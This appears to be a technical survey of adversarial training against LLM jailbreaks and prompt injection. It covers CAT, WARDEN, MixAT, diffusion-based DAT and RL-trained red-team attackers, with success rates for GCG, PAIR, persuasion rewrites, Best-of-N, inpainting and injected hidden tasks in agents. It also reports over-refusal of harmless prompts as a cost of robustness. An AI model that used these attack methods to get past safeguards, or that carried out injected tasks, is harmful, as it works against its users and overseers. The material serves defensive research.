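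One informal explanation is that different attacks exploit the same weaknesses. If whether a model refuses or complies depends on a few directions in its internal state, gradient search will find the shortest way along them, and an attack made of real words has to move the state in roughly the same directions. Stabilising the model along those directions would then help against both. Xhonneux and colleagues have some evidence for a link. The loss under embedding attack and the loss under GCG had a correlation of 0.99 across versions of Gemma, although they tested only a small number. They also found that an embedding attack with no limit on its size broke every model they trained. CAT makes refusals stable near the requests it trains on, but the model can still produce the harmful reply.

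Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, looked for a proof in a much simpler setting, based on in-context learning, which is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The prompt contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ = wᵀxᵢ for a hidden vector w, and the model must predict y for a new x. An embedding matrix W multiplies each x before the model processes it. During training, the adversary adds a vector of length up to ε to each embedded example Wxᵢ. At test time, a different adversary changes each of the last M examples by up to ρ before they are multiplied by W, which represents an attack that appends tokens to a prompt.

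They prove an upper limit on the expected squared error under the test attack:

$$R \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. More altered examples, or larger alterations, raise the limit. A larger training radius ε lowers it, which is the result Fu and Wang wanted. But because of the fourth powers, ε matters only when it is comparable to σ_min. If σ_min is 1, an ε of 1 halves the first term, an ε of 0.5 lowers it by about 6%, and an ε of 0.05 has practically no effect.

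The proof depends on several simplifications. The model has a single layer of linear attention, without the nonlinear step that real models use, and does regression instead of generating text. Fu and Wang assume particular initial parameters and an embedding with no more dimensions than the input. They also minimise an upper bound on the adversarial loss, because the loss itself has no convenient solution.

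A larger gap is that the test attack changes its examples continuously, whereas a real attacker has to choose tokens. Multiplying by W turns an input change of length ρ into an embedding change of length at most σ_max·ρ, where σ_max is the largest singular value of W. A large enough ε therefore covers every change the test attack can make. No comparable limit applies when an attacker rewrites a whole request, so the theorem helps explain resistance to small input changes more than resistance to PAIR.

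The solution also suggests why making a model more robust makes it less useful. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, ε² appears where ridge regression has its penalty, and increasing ε² shrinks every prediction towards zero. A model that always predicts zero is unaffected by altered examples but useless, like a chat model that refuses every request.

Since both very large and very small singular values raise the limit, Fu and Wang add a penalty on their spread to CAT's loss:

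$$L_{\text{ER-CAT}} = L_{\text{CAT}}+\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

This regulariser was tested on six models. Each attack prompt got five attempts, and the success rate is the fraction of all attempts that worked. Utility is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's reply to an older reference model's.

The results are mixed. On Llama 2, the regulariser cut GCG's success from 23.6% to 15.6% and PAIR's from 13.4% to 4.6%, while utility fell only from 67.5% to 65.8%. On Vicuna 7B, utility rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, but GCG's success also rose, from 12.6% to 16.4%, and PAIR's doubled to 16.0%. On Llama 3.1, utility dropped from 45.7% to 29.7% with no clear gain in robustness.

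The main comparison also changed the weight of the adversarial loss, which was 0.1 with the regulariser and 0.5 without it. The lower weight alone could explain why Vicuna became more useful and easier to attack. Fu and Wang acknowledge that varying β between 0.2 and 1.0 made surprisingly little difference, so the evidence that the singular values are responsible is weak.

### Giving hard examples more weight

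CAT averages its loss over the harmful requests in a batch, so a few requests on which the model still fails badly can disappear among many that it already refuses. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, address this with WARDEN, which leaves the attack alone and changes the average. WARDEN lets an adversary choose the weights of the examples to make the total loss as high as possible, provided the weights stay within a distance r of equal weighting (measured by KL divergence). The problem reduces to a formula with one extra variable, λ:

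$$\min_\theta\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big\{\lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\big]\Big\}$$

Lᵢ is the adversarial loss on example i and κ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. In effect, each example gets a weight proportional to e^(Lᵢ/(λ+κ)). Suppose a batch has three examples with a loss of 1 and one with a loss of 3. If λ+κ is 10, the hard example gets 29% of the weight, close to an equal share of 25%. If λ+κ is 1, it gets 71%.

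Zhang and colleagues either learn λ along with the model or solve for the best value at every step. Solving for it worked better. On Mistral 7B, it cut the average attack success rate against CAPO from 44.1% to 20.6%, and the model still answered 95% of harmless requests, down from 97.5%. With λ fixed at 5, the attack success rate was 53.6%, worse than with CAPO alone. Robustness was best with the radius r at about 0.1 and fell above that, presumably because a few examples then dominated training.

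Adding WARDEN to CAT on Mistral lowered average attack success from 10.0% to about 5.7%, mostly by reducing GCG's success from 32.5% to 17.5%. Some other gains came with heavy over-refusal. On Zephyr 7B, average attack success under CAPO fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Llama 3, one version reached 0% attack success but answered only 65% of harmless requests, down from 100%.

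These averages cover direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, GCG and AutoDAN (an automated search for jailbreak prompts). They leave out PAIR, the attack that did best against CAT in Xhonneux and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that WARDEN cannot give weight to an attack that is missing from the training data.

### MixAT

In *MixAT* (2025), Dékány, Balauca and colleagues changed the place where the perturbation starts. Before training on a request, MixAT has a language model rewrite it with one of 40 persuasion strategies, a published attack known as PAP. It then runs CAT's gradient search around the embeddings of the rewritten request. If R(x) is the set of rewrites of x, the allowed inputs are

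$$N(x)=\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

where x′ + δ means the embeddings of x′ with δ added. By default, half of the training batches use rewrites and half use the plain request. With too few rewrites the model stayed vulnerable to PAP, and with too many it could become more vulnerable to plain requests.

The rewrites cost less than a dollar per training run. Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B with MixAT in four hours on two A100s, at an estimated $11, compared with $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2. By this estimate, CAT costs about a tenth as much as R2D2, a far smaller saving than one would expect from the number of passes. MixAT was cheaper than CAT because it ran for 300 steps instead of 760. Adding GCG attacks to 10% of the training mix raised its cost to $80.

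To measure robustness, they ran several attacks on the same 40 HarmBench requests and calculated the percentage of requests for which at least one attack worked, which they call the at-least-one attack success rate (ALO-ASR). The table gives results for Zephyr. ALO-ASR combines seven tests, including four that the table omits. The last column is the share of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts that the model refused.

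| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | ALO-ASR | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100 | 1.2 |
| R2D2 | 65.0 | 7.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 66.4 |
| CAT | 40.0 | 42.5 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 49.2 |
| PAP rewrites only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 6.0 |
| MixAT | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 26.0 |
| MixAT with GCG | 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 43.6 |

No single attack succeeded on more than 42.5% of requests to the CAT model, but at least one attack succeeded on 70% of them, because different attacks succeeded on different requests. An average over attacks would not show this. But adding another attack can only raise ALO-ASR, so figures from different sets of attacks are not comparable.

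Each method worked best against attacks similar to its training examples. R2D2 trained on GCG strings and stopped GCG completely, but PAP still worked on 65% of requests. Training on PAP rewrites alone protected well against PAP but poorly against GCG. MixAT resisted PAP and also PAIR, which it had not trained on, probably because both attacks reword the request. It remained most vulnerable to GCG.

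Dékány and colleagues also tried a version called DualAT, which trains on rewrites and on perturbed plain requests but never perturbs a rewrite. Its ALO-ASR was 22.5% on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama 3, against 15% and 25% for MixAT. This suggests that perturbing the rewrites helps more than just training on both kinds of example, though the differences are only three of 40 requests on Zephyr and five of 40 on Llama 3. With so few requests, MixAT's 15% on Zephyr has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 29%, still far below CAT's 70%.

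MixAT kept its advantage in robustness on larger models, but it refused many harmless prompts. On Qwen2.5 32B, it had an ALO-ASR of 7.5% and refused 53% of XSTest, while CAT had an ALO-ASR of 82.5% and refused 58%. On Llama 3, the released LAT model had a higher ALO-ASR than MixAT (40% against 25%) but refused less of XSTest (36% against 60%), so a developer who cares about usefulness might reasonably prefer LAT. However, when Dékány and colleagues retrained LAT with its public code, its ALO-ASR was 67.5%.

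An attack's success rate on the same model can also differ greatly between studies. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against their CAT-trained Zephyr model, and they report both 40% and 60% for the R2D2 model. Dékány and colleagues tested the released versions of both models and found 42.5% for CAT and 7.5% for R2D2, which reverses the ranking. The two studies used different sets of 40 requests, and PAIR's results can also depend on which model rewrites the prompts and how many attempts it gets.

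### What adapts during training

CAT, LAT and MixAT all recompute δ against the current model at every step. To find out how much this matters, Dékány and colleagues trained a static version of MixAT with adversarial examples generated against the original model. ALO-ASR rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. Adapting to the current model therefore accounts for a large part of MixAT's robustness.

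The set of harmful requests stays the same throughout training, and so do the replies that the search tries to produce. MixAT rewrites the requests, but it uses the same 40 strategies whether or not the model has already learned to resist them. WARDEN gives more weight to the requests that the model still handles poorly, but adds no new ones. As the model improves, these methods keep finding new perturbations of the same requests, but they cannot propose a request that the developer left out. Hu and colleagues later tested models trained in these ways on harmful prompts sampled from a diffusion model that generates text, and many of the prompts succeeded.

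## Sampling new prompts from a diffusion model

CAT, LAT and MixAT train on a fixed list of requests. Hu and colleagues developed Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) to extend this list with prompts sampled from a diffusion language model, a text generator that can generate a prompt from a given reply. DAT then perturbs the embeddings of these prompts much as CAT does.

### Coverage error and search error

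Let q̃ be the distribution of harmful replies y in natural language, together with the prompts x that lead to them. The loss L is high here when the model is likely to give the harmful reply. The population robust risk is the average worst-case loss over this whole distribution:

$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\tilde q}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The empirical robust risk is the same average over the n examples in a training set:

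$$R_{\text{emp}}(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)$$

Adversarial training does not quite minimise either of them. A gradient search finds some perturbation for each example, usually not the worst one, and training lowers the average loss at the perturbations it found. If R̂ is that average, its distance from the population risk has two parts:

$$R_{\text{pop}}-\hat R=\underbrace{(R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{emp}})}_{\text{coverage error}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{emp}}-\hat R)}_{\text{search error}}$$

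The search error is never negative, because no search can exceed the maximum, and a better search reduces it. The coverage error depends on which examples are in the training set. If R̂ is 0.05, R_emp is 0.08 and R_pop is 0.40, a perfect search would close only 0.03 of the 0.35 gap between R̂ and R_pop. Hu and colleagues think that research on adversarial training has concentrated on the search and neglected coverage.

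They also distinguish model-specific prompts from data-specific ones. A model-specific prompt exploits a quirk of one model, as a GCG string often does. A data-specific prompt is natural text that tends to precede harmful replies in training data, so it should work on many models. The difference is one of degree. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) optimised GCG strings on Llama 3 8B and also tested them on other models. The strings succeeded on 70% of requests on Llama 3 8B and 72% on Qwen2.5 7B, but only 29% on Phi-4-mini, where GCG reached 97% when it attacked the model directly.

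### Working backwards from a reply

Most chat models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. Such a model gives the probability of a reply given a prompt, q(y | x). An attacker wants to sample a prompt given a reply. An autoregressive model offers no direct way to do this, so GCG and PAIR have to search for prompts.

The usual kind of diffusion language model learns by filling gaps. During training it sees texts with a random share of the tokens hidden, and it predicts the hidden tokens from those on both sides. To write a new text, it starts with every position hidden and fills them in over many steps. Because it has learned the joint distribution of whole texts, prompts and replies included, one can hold a reply y* fixed and let the model fill in the prompt:

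$$p(x\mid y^*)=\frac{p(x,y^*)}{p(y^*)}$$

Lüdke and colleagues call this inpainting, after the technique for filling in missing parts of an image. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) describes the output as the prompts most likely to appear with the reply in real data.

Even if only one sampled prompt in a thousand works, 2,000 independent samples will include a success 86% of the time. Using 2,000 prompts per request and no access to the target model, Lüdke and colleagues succeeded on 98 of 100 requests against a LAT-trained Llama 3 and 88 against a MixAT-trained one. When they instead used 2,000 paraphrases of each request from an uncensored Llama model, they succeeded on 59% and 20% of requests, respectively. The success of these plain paraphrases supports Hu and colleagues' diagnosis better than the inpainting results alone would.

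The attack depends on how well the diffusion model has learned the joint distribution of prompts and replies. Versions fine-tuned to answer questions worked poorly, apparently because the fine-tuning taught them to predict replies from prompts and weakened their ability to predict prompts from replies. Lüdke and colleagues also report that success rises with the amount of pretraining. Against the MixAT model, the attack succeeded on 5% of requests with a generator trained on 580 billion tokens, 80% with one trained on 2.3 trillion, and 88% with one trained on 20 trillion. Most of the increase is between the first two generators, and the first had also begun its training as an autoregressive model, so the number of tokens may not be the main cause.

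### From 1,000 candidates to 16 training prompts

DAT starts from a set of harmful behaviours, each with an example of a harmful reply. For each behaviour, the diffusion model samples 1,000 candidate prompts that could have led to that reply. Each candidate's score is the probability that the target model, before any adversarial training, assigns to the reply given that prompt. DAT keeps the 16 highest-scoring candidates.

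At each training step, DAT uses a gradient search to perturb the embeddings of these prompts, then trains the model on the perturbed embeddings with CAT's toward and away losses. The other half of the data is ordinary conversations, on which a KL penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

Hu and colleagues set the radius of the perturbation to ten million, so in practice only the number and size of the gradient steps limit the search. The search takes 20 steps for Llama 3 8B and 40 for Qwen2.5 14B. They also removed the original CAT's tight limit from their CAT baseline. This makes the comparison with DAT fairer, but the baseline is no longer the model that Xhonneux and colleagues tested.

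An infinite radius also makes the two errors harder to distinguish. If δ can be any size, a perturbation can turn one prompt's embeddings into those of any other prompt of the same length, so the true inner maximum no longer depends on the starting prompt. In practice the starting prompt still matters, because the search reaches only part of the space in 20 steps. Better starting prompts therefore help DAT by starting the search in regions it would not otherwise reach.

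DAT does not train its generator against the defender, unlike the methods in later sections, which train attackers by reward. The defender influences the choice of prompts only once, through the filter. The 16 prompts then stay fixed, while the perturbations around them adapt at every step. As the defender learns to refuse these prompts, DAT does not search for others that still work.

Sampling can be steered towards prompts that work on a particular target. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* reports that steering can raise the success rate but adds a lot of computation. Lüdke and colleagues found that steering did no better than spending the same compute on more unsteered samples, though it had little room to improve because unsteered sampling already succeeded on nearly every request.

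### The fidelity bound

Hu and colleagues justify the use of a diffusion model with a theorem. Let R_diff be the population robust risk with prompts drawn from the diffusion model instead of from natural language. Assume that the loss always lies between −M and M. Assume also that the two distributions of prompts for a given harmful reply differ by at most ε on average, measured by total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one set of prompts, so it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Then

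$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

If a function stays between −M and M, its averages under two distributions differ by at most 2M times the total variation distance between the distributions. Applying this bound to the robust loss for each harmful reply and averaging over replies proves the result.

With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 0.2. If training lowered R_diff to −0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1, the population risk would be at most −0.5.

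Nobody has measured ε, though, and it may be large. If 30% of real prompts contained a spelling mistake and the diffusion model never made one, ε would be at least 0.3 even if the two distributions were otherwise identical. At ε = 1 the bound is 2M, which is uninformative because any two risks on this scale differ by at most 2M.

Even a small ε would be too coarse for jailbreaks. The risk is an average over prompts, but an attacker can try many prompts and needs only one to work. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand has about a 64% chance of failing at least once in 1,024 independent attempts. ε would have to be below about 0.001 to distinguish that model from one that never fails.

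DAT also does not minimise R_diff exactly. The theorem covers all harmful replies and all the prompts that the diffusion model might generate for them, while DAT trains on a limited set of replies and 16 filtered prompts for each. By design, the filter moves the training prompts away from the distribution in the theorem. The theorem gives a reason to prefer a more faithful generator, but evidence that DAT works has to come from experiments.

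### Results on two models

The table shows the percentage of test requests on which each attack succeeded. GCG and PAIR attack each model directly. Best-of-N makes 1,000 copies of a request with random changes to its letters and word order, and the direct attack samples 1,000 replies to the unchanged request. Inpainting tries 1,024 prompts from the diffusion model. An attack succeeds if StrongREJECT, a judge model that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, scores any reply above 0.5. The last column shows the percentage of XSTest prompts that the model answered.

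| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | At least one attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
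| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MixAT | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

At least one attack worked on 36% of requests to the DAT-trained Llama, compared with 77% for MixAT, the next best. On Qwen the figures were 18% and 75%.

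The row for diffusion prompts only shows DAT without the embedding perturbations, and it is the best evidence that coverage and search are separate problems. That model resisted inpainting but failed on 88% of requests under Best-of-N, which only scrambles the text. The CAT model had no failures under Best-of-N but failed on 88% of requests under inpainting. DAT resisted both attacks, though the perturbations did not help against inpainting. The model trained without them failed less often under that attack (23%, compared with 32% for DAT) and answered more of XSTest.

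The poor result for *MixAT* is more surprising, since its training included rewrites in ordinary language. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because it relied on model-specific attacks such as GCG, but that explains only part of the result. The rewrites all rephrase the original request, while a diffusion model can produce a quite different kind of passage that happens to lead to the same reply.

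DAT made the models refuse many more harmless prompts. Llama answered 66.0% of XSTest prompts before DAT and 46.4% after, the same as after CAT and close to the results for LAT and MixAT. The DAT-trained Qwen answered fewer than the CAT-trained one. It also lost more general ability. Its score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 86.2% to 81.6% after DAT, but only to 85.6% after CAT. Llama had no comparable loss.

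A developer can give up some of DAT's robustness to get a model that answers more prompts. Hu and colleagues trained further versions with different weights on the KL penalty and different numbers of attack steps. DAT resisted inpainting better than CAT and MixAT at every level of XSTest compliance they compared. When they tuned it to answer nearly as many prompts as the original Llama, it was about as robust as the earlier methods.

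### How many prompts, and which ones

When Hu and colleagues raised the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, inpainting's success rate on Llama fell from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed at around 40%. The main DAT model also used 16 prompts but failed on 32% of requests. It answered more of XSTest, which probably explains its higher failure rate.

The choice of prompts mattered even more. With compliance held equal, inpainting succeeded on 22% of requests when Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 highest-scoring candidates out of 1,000, and on 61% when they trained on the 16 lowest-scoring. Training on a single high-scoring prompt per behaviour gave better protection than training on 16 low-scoring ones, with inpainting succeeding on 54% of requests.

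Hu and colleagues conclude that the training prompts must be data-specific. Their experiment doesn't quite test this, because both sets of prompts came from the same diffusion model and the filter ranked them by how well they worked on the target. The result shows that effective attacks make better training examples than ineffective ones. Isolating the value of natural, data-specific text would require comparing the 16 best diffusion prompts with 16 equally effective prompts from another source, such as PAIR or GCG.

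### A test close to the training data

DAT's advantage comes almost entirely from the Inpainting column of the table. The Inpainting attack uses the same sampling method that produced DAT's training prompts, so the model had trained on text of the same style. It had not simply memorised the answers, since the test behaviours come from a different benchmark. Defences usually do well against attacks that resemble their training examples, as R2D2 did against GCG.

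One can estimate how the models compare when the inpainting attack is excluded. The share of requests broken by at least one of the other four attacks is at least the highest of their four success rates and at most the sum of the four. On Llama, this share is between 8% and 18% for DAT, 13% and 17% for CAT, and 4% and 10% for MixAT. DAT might be slightly better or slightly worse than CAT, and MixAT may well be the most robust of the three. On Qwen, the ranges are 5–8% for DAT, 5–7% for MixAT and 14–34% for CAT, so DAT clearly beats CAT but does not clearly beat MixAT.

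Whether inpainting deserves so much weight depends on whether its prompts are a fair sample of the ways people might ask for something harmful. If they are, a model that resists them has become safer in ordinary use, and the overlap with training is no more of a problem than training and testing an image classifier on photographs. If they mainly reflect how one diffusion model writes, DAT may have learned to recognise that style. None of the five attacks in the main comparison translates a request or puts it in the past tense, although failures on such requests motivated the work. The paraphrasing attack that Lüdke and colleagues used on LAT and MixAT would be a useful independent test of DAT, as would inpainting with a different diffusion model.

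The gap also looks smaller when measured per prompt. If every request were equally vulnerable, breaking 88% of them with 1,024 prompts each would imply that about one prompt in 480 works, and breaking 32% would imply about one in 2,650. On this rough calculation, DAT made a sampled prompt five to six times less likely to succeed than CAT did. That is a real improvement, but an attacker could offset it by sampling five to six times as many prompts.

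### How much depends on the judge

When one positive score among 1,024 replies is enough to count a request as broken, rare errors by the judge add up. A judge that flagged one harmless reply in a thousand would mark about 64% of requests as broken even if every reply were harmless.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.5, the threshold used for DAT. The labellers rated only 1,437 of them, about 22%, as harmful. The replies came from four models without adversarial training and from attacks such as GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N, so this error rate may not apply to inpainting or to DAT. The study recommends counting a request as broken only after several replies to it have been scored as harmful. It provides some of the strongest evidence against the counting rule used for DAT, and two of its contributors,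 Schwinn and Günnemann, also co-wrote the DAT paper.

The direct attack and Best-of-N rarely succeeded against the trained models under the same rule, which suggests that StrongREJECT seldom scores a plain refusal as harmful. Inpainting is more vulnerable to judge errors because a sampled prompt can be milder than the original request. The model may then give a harmless answer on an alarming subject, which is harder to judge than a refusal.

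*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) tested inpainting with 512 attempts at each of 100 requests, using two thresholds for counting an attack as successful. At 0.5, the attack succeeded on 94% of requests against the original Llama and 79% against the LAT-trained Llama that Hu and colleagues had also tested. At 0.8, the rates were 55% and 19%. By the stricter threshold, LAT protected the model considerably, whereas the DAT comparison makes LAT look almost useless against this attack.

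Even at the stricter threshold, the judge made many errors. Limbach and colleagues checked every reply it had marked as positive when inpainting was used against a model with Circuit Breakers, a defence that makes a model's output incoherent when it starts to produce something harmful. The attack success rate fell from 36.7% by the judge's scores to 11.7% by human labels, although only one person did the labelling. They also found a bug in the original inpainting code, which its developers have since fixed. DAT appeared before the fix, and it is unclear how much the bug affected its training prompts or tests.

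A higher threshold would probably lower the figures for both DAT and LAT, so DAT could still do better than LAT. Limbach and colleagues did not test DAT, but they did show that inpainting without further training is far from the strongest attack of its kind. After they trained the diffusion model on prompts that had worked against the LAT-trained Llama, the attack's success rate at the stricter threshold rose from 19% to 51%.

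## Collecting attacks against a fixed model

The diffusion model behind DAT samples prompts without learning which of them work. A developer can instead train an attacker by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward. In the simplest arrangement, the developer freezes the target, trains the attacker against it, keeps every attack that worked and retrains the target on the collection. If θ₀ stands for the frozen target's parameters, the attacker's objective is

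$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\phi,\; y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

where r(x, y) is high when the reply y is bad. The attacker therefore adapts closely to θ₀ but never encounters the retrained model. This makes the variety of the collection especially important, because the attacker gets no later chance to find what it missed.

### Success at the expense of variety

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained an early attacker of this kind to write questions that would draw offensive replies from a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind chatbot. The attacker began as a copy of the language model underneath the chatbot. Before any training for the task, it wrote 500,000 questions, and 3.7% of them led to replies that a classifier rated offensive.

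The researchers fine-tuned the attacker on those successful questions and then applied reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r(x,y) = -\log\big(1-p_{\text{off}}(x,y)\big)$$

where p_off is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. The reward is 0.69 at a probability of 50% and 4.6 at 99%. Nothing in it favours variety, so Perez and colleagues added a KL penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned attacker. The penalty had a weight of α and the reinforcement-learning loss a weight of 1 − α.

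With α at 0.4, the attacker's questions were about as effective and as varied as those of paid human testers. With α at 0.3, more than 40% of questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible". The chatbot often answered badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, and the attacker had learned to exploit this. Training the chatbot on such questions would teach it little beyond how to answer questions about invisibility.

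Perez and colleagues did not retrain the chatbot, but they suggested training it to make its offensive replies less likely, or training it together with the attacker.

### Choosing varied goals first

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get varied attacks by separating the generation of goals from the training of the attacker. A language model first writes thousands of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging success. For example, one harmless goal for prompt injection was to make the target urge daily exercise. A judge model estimates the probability that the target's reply meets the goal, and that probability is the attacker's reward. Because each goal has its own test, an attacker that always pursues the same goal gets little reward.

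It could still use one trick for every goal. Beutel and colleagues therefore have the attacker make several attempts at each goal, with its earlier attempts in view, and reward each new attempt p_T for differing from the most similar earlier one:

$$R_{\text{div}} = 1-\max_{t<T}\,\text{sim}\big(e_{\text{style}}(p_t),\,e_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big),\qquad e_{\text{style}}(p)=e(p)-e(p)P$$

Here e(p) is an embedding of the whole attack and sim is cosine similarity. The matrix P projects an embedding onto the directions spanned by the goals. Subtracting that projection removes most of the subject matter and should leave the style.

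They multiply this reward by the reward for success and by two further terms. One keeps the first attempt close to an example written for the goal. The other penalises length, because the attacker could otherwise look original by adding arbitrary text. Multiplying the terms stops the attacker from neglecting one aim for another. An attack that scores 1.0 for success and 0.1 for difference earns 0.1, less than the 0.25 for an attack that scores 0.5 on both. Adding the scores would reverse that ranking.

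The table shows their results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over ten attempts at each goal and three training runs. An attempt succeeds if OpenAI's moderation classifier scores the reply above 0.5. A higher diversity score means the attacks are less alike. The curiosity reward, from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024), penalises similarity to attacks from earlier batches.

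| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Varied goals and reward for new style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Giving the attacker varied goals made its attacks much more diverse but modestly reduced their success rate. However, the attacks often didn't match the goals. Only 15% succeeded on the goal-specific tests with varied goals alone, and only 3% when the attacker also had multiple attempts. The attacker had mostly learned to trigger the moderation classifier, which supplied half of the success reward. In the prompt-injection experiments, where the goal-specific test was the only measure of success, the full method reached 35%, compared with 2% for the prompted attacker.

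Beutel and colleagues also read the attacks and found that those from the curiosity-trained attacker looked fairly uniform despite their diversity scores. This is an early sign that similarity between embeddings is an unreliable measure of variety.

A later attacker from NVIDIA also starts from a list of goals. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning raised the attacker's success rate on training goals from 34% to 85%, but its successful attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's. Adding a reward for diversity helped in some runs and ruined the attacker in others.

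Neither group retrained its target model on the attacks, so their experiments show what an attacker gives up for variety, but not whether training on more varied attacks makes the model more robust.

### More attacks, weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) carried out that missing step for prompt injection. It studied agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email or banking software. Each test pairs a task from the user with a second task that an outsider hid in the data the agent reads. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the hidden task.

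They compared two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025, *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*) and PISmith (Yin and colleagues, 2026). Each attacked the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on 560 task pairs for 250 training steps. PISmith broke 68.75% of the pairs at least once and produced 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282, although it tried twice as many candidates.

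He and colleagues then retrained Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested the resulting models on 40 task pairs from AgentDojo, a different benchmark. They used three attacks that had not appeared in training. ChatInject is static and imitates the markers that separate messages in a chat. TAP and a genetic search are adaptive. Both use a second language model to rewrite the injection after each failure, for up to about 250 attempts per task pair, and count as successful if any attempt works. The worst-case ASR is the highest of the three attacks' success rates.

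The model retrained by reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks had a worst-case ASR of 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the one retrained on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's collection was larger but produced the weaker defence, as Zorz reported.

He and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the agent to repeat the actions it took when no injection was present. The table shows each worst-case ASR as the number of task pairs broken out of 40. The last column is for PIPETTE's own attacker, described below.

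| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's attacks gave a worse result in three of the four setups, but only the first gap is large. The totals for the other three setups are 24 of 120 for PISmith and 22 of 120 for RL-Hammer. The Llama setups are also a weak test of whether a bigger collection helps, because the two attackers had collected almost the same number of attacks there (1,783 and 1,671).

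Even the gap of 19 to 11 could be chance. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a z of about 1.85 and a two-sided p-value of 0.06. A paired test would be better because both models faced the same 40 task pairs, but its result depends on how many pairs broke both models. If all 11 pairs that broke one model also broke the other, the p-value would be about 0.008. With no overlap, it would be about 0.20. Neither test accounts for variation between training runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning. In Beutel and colleagues' experiments, the success rate of the curiosity-trained attacker varied by 42 percentage points either way.

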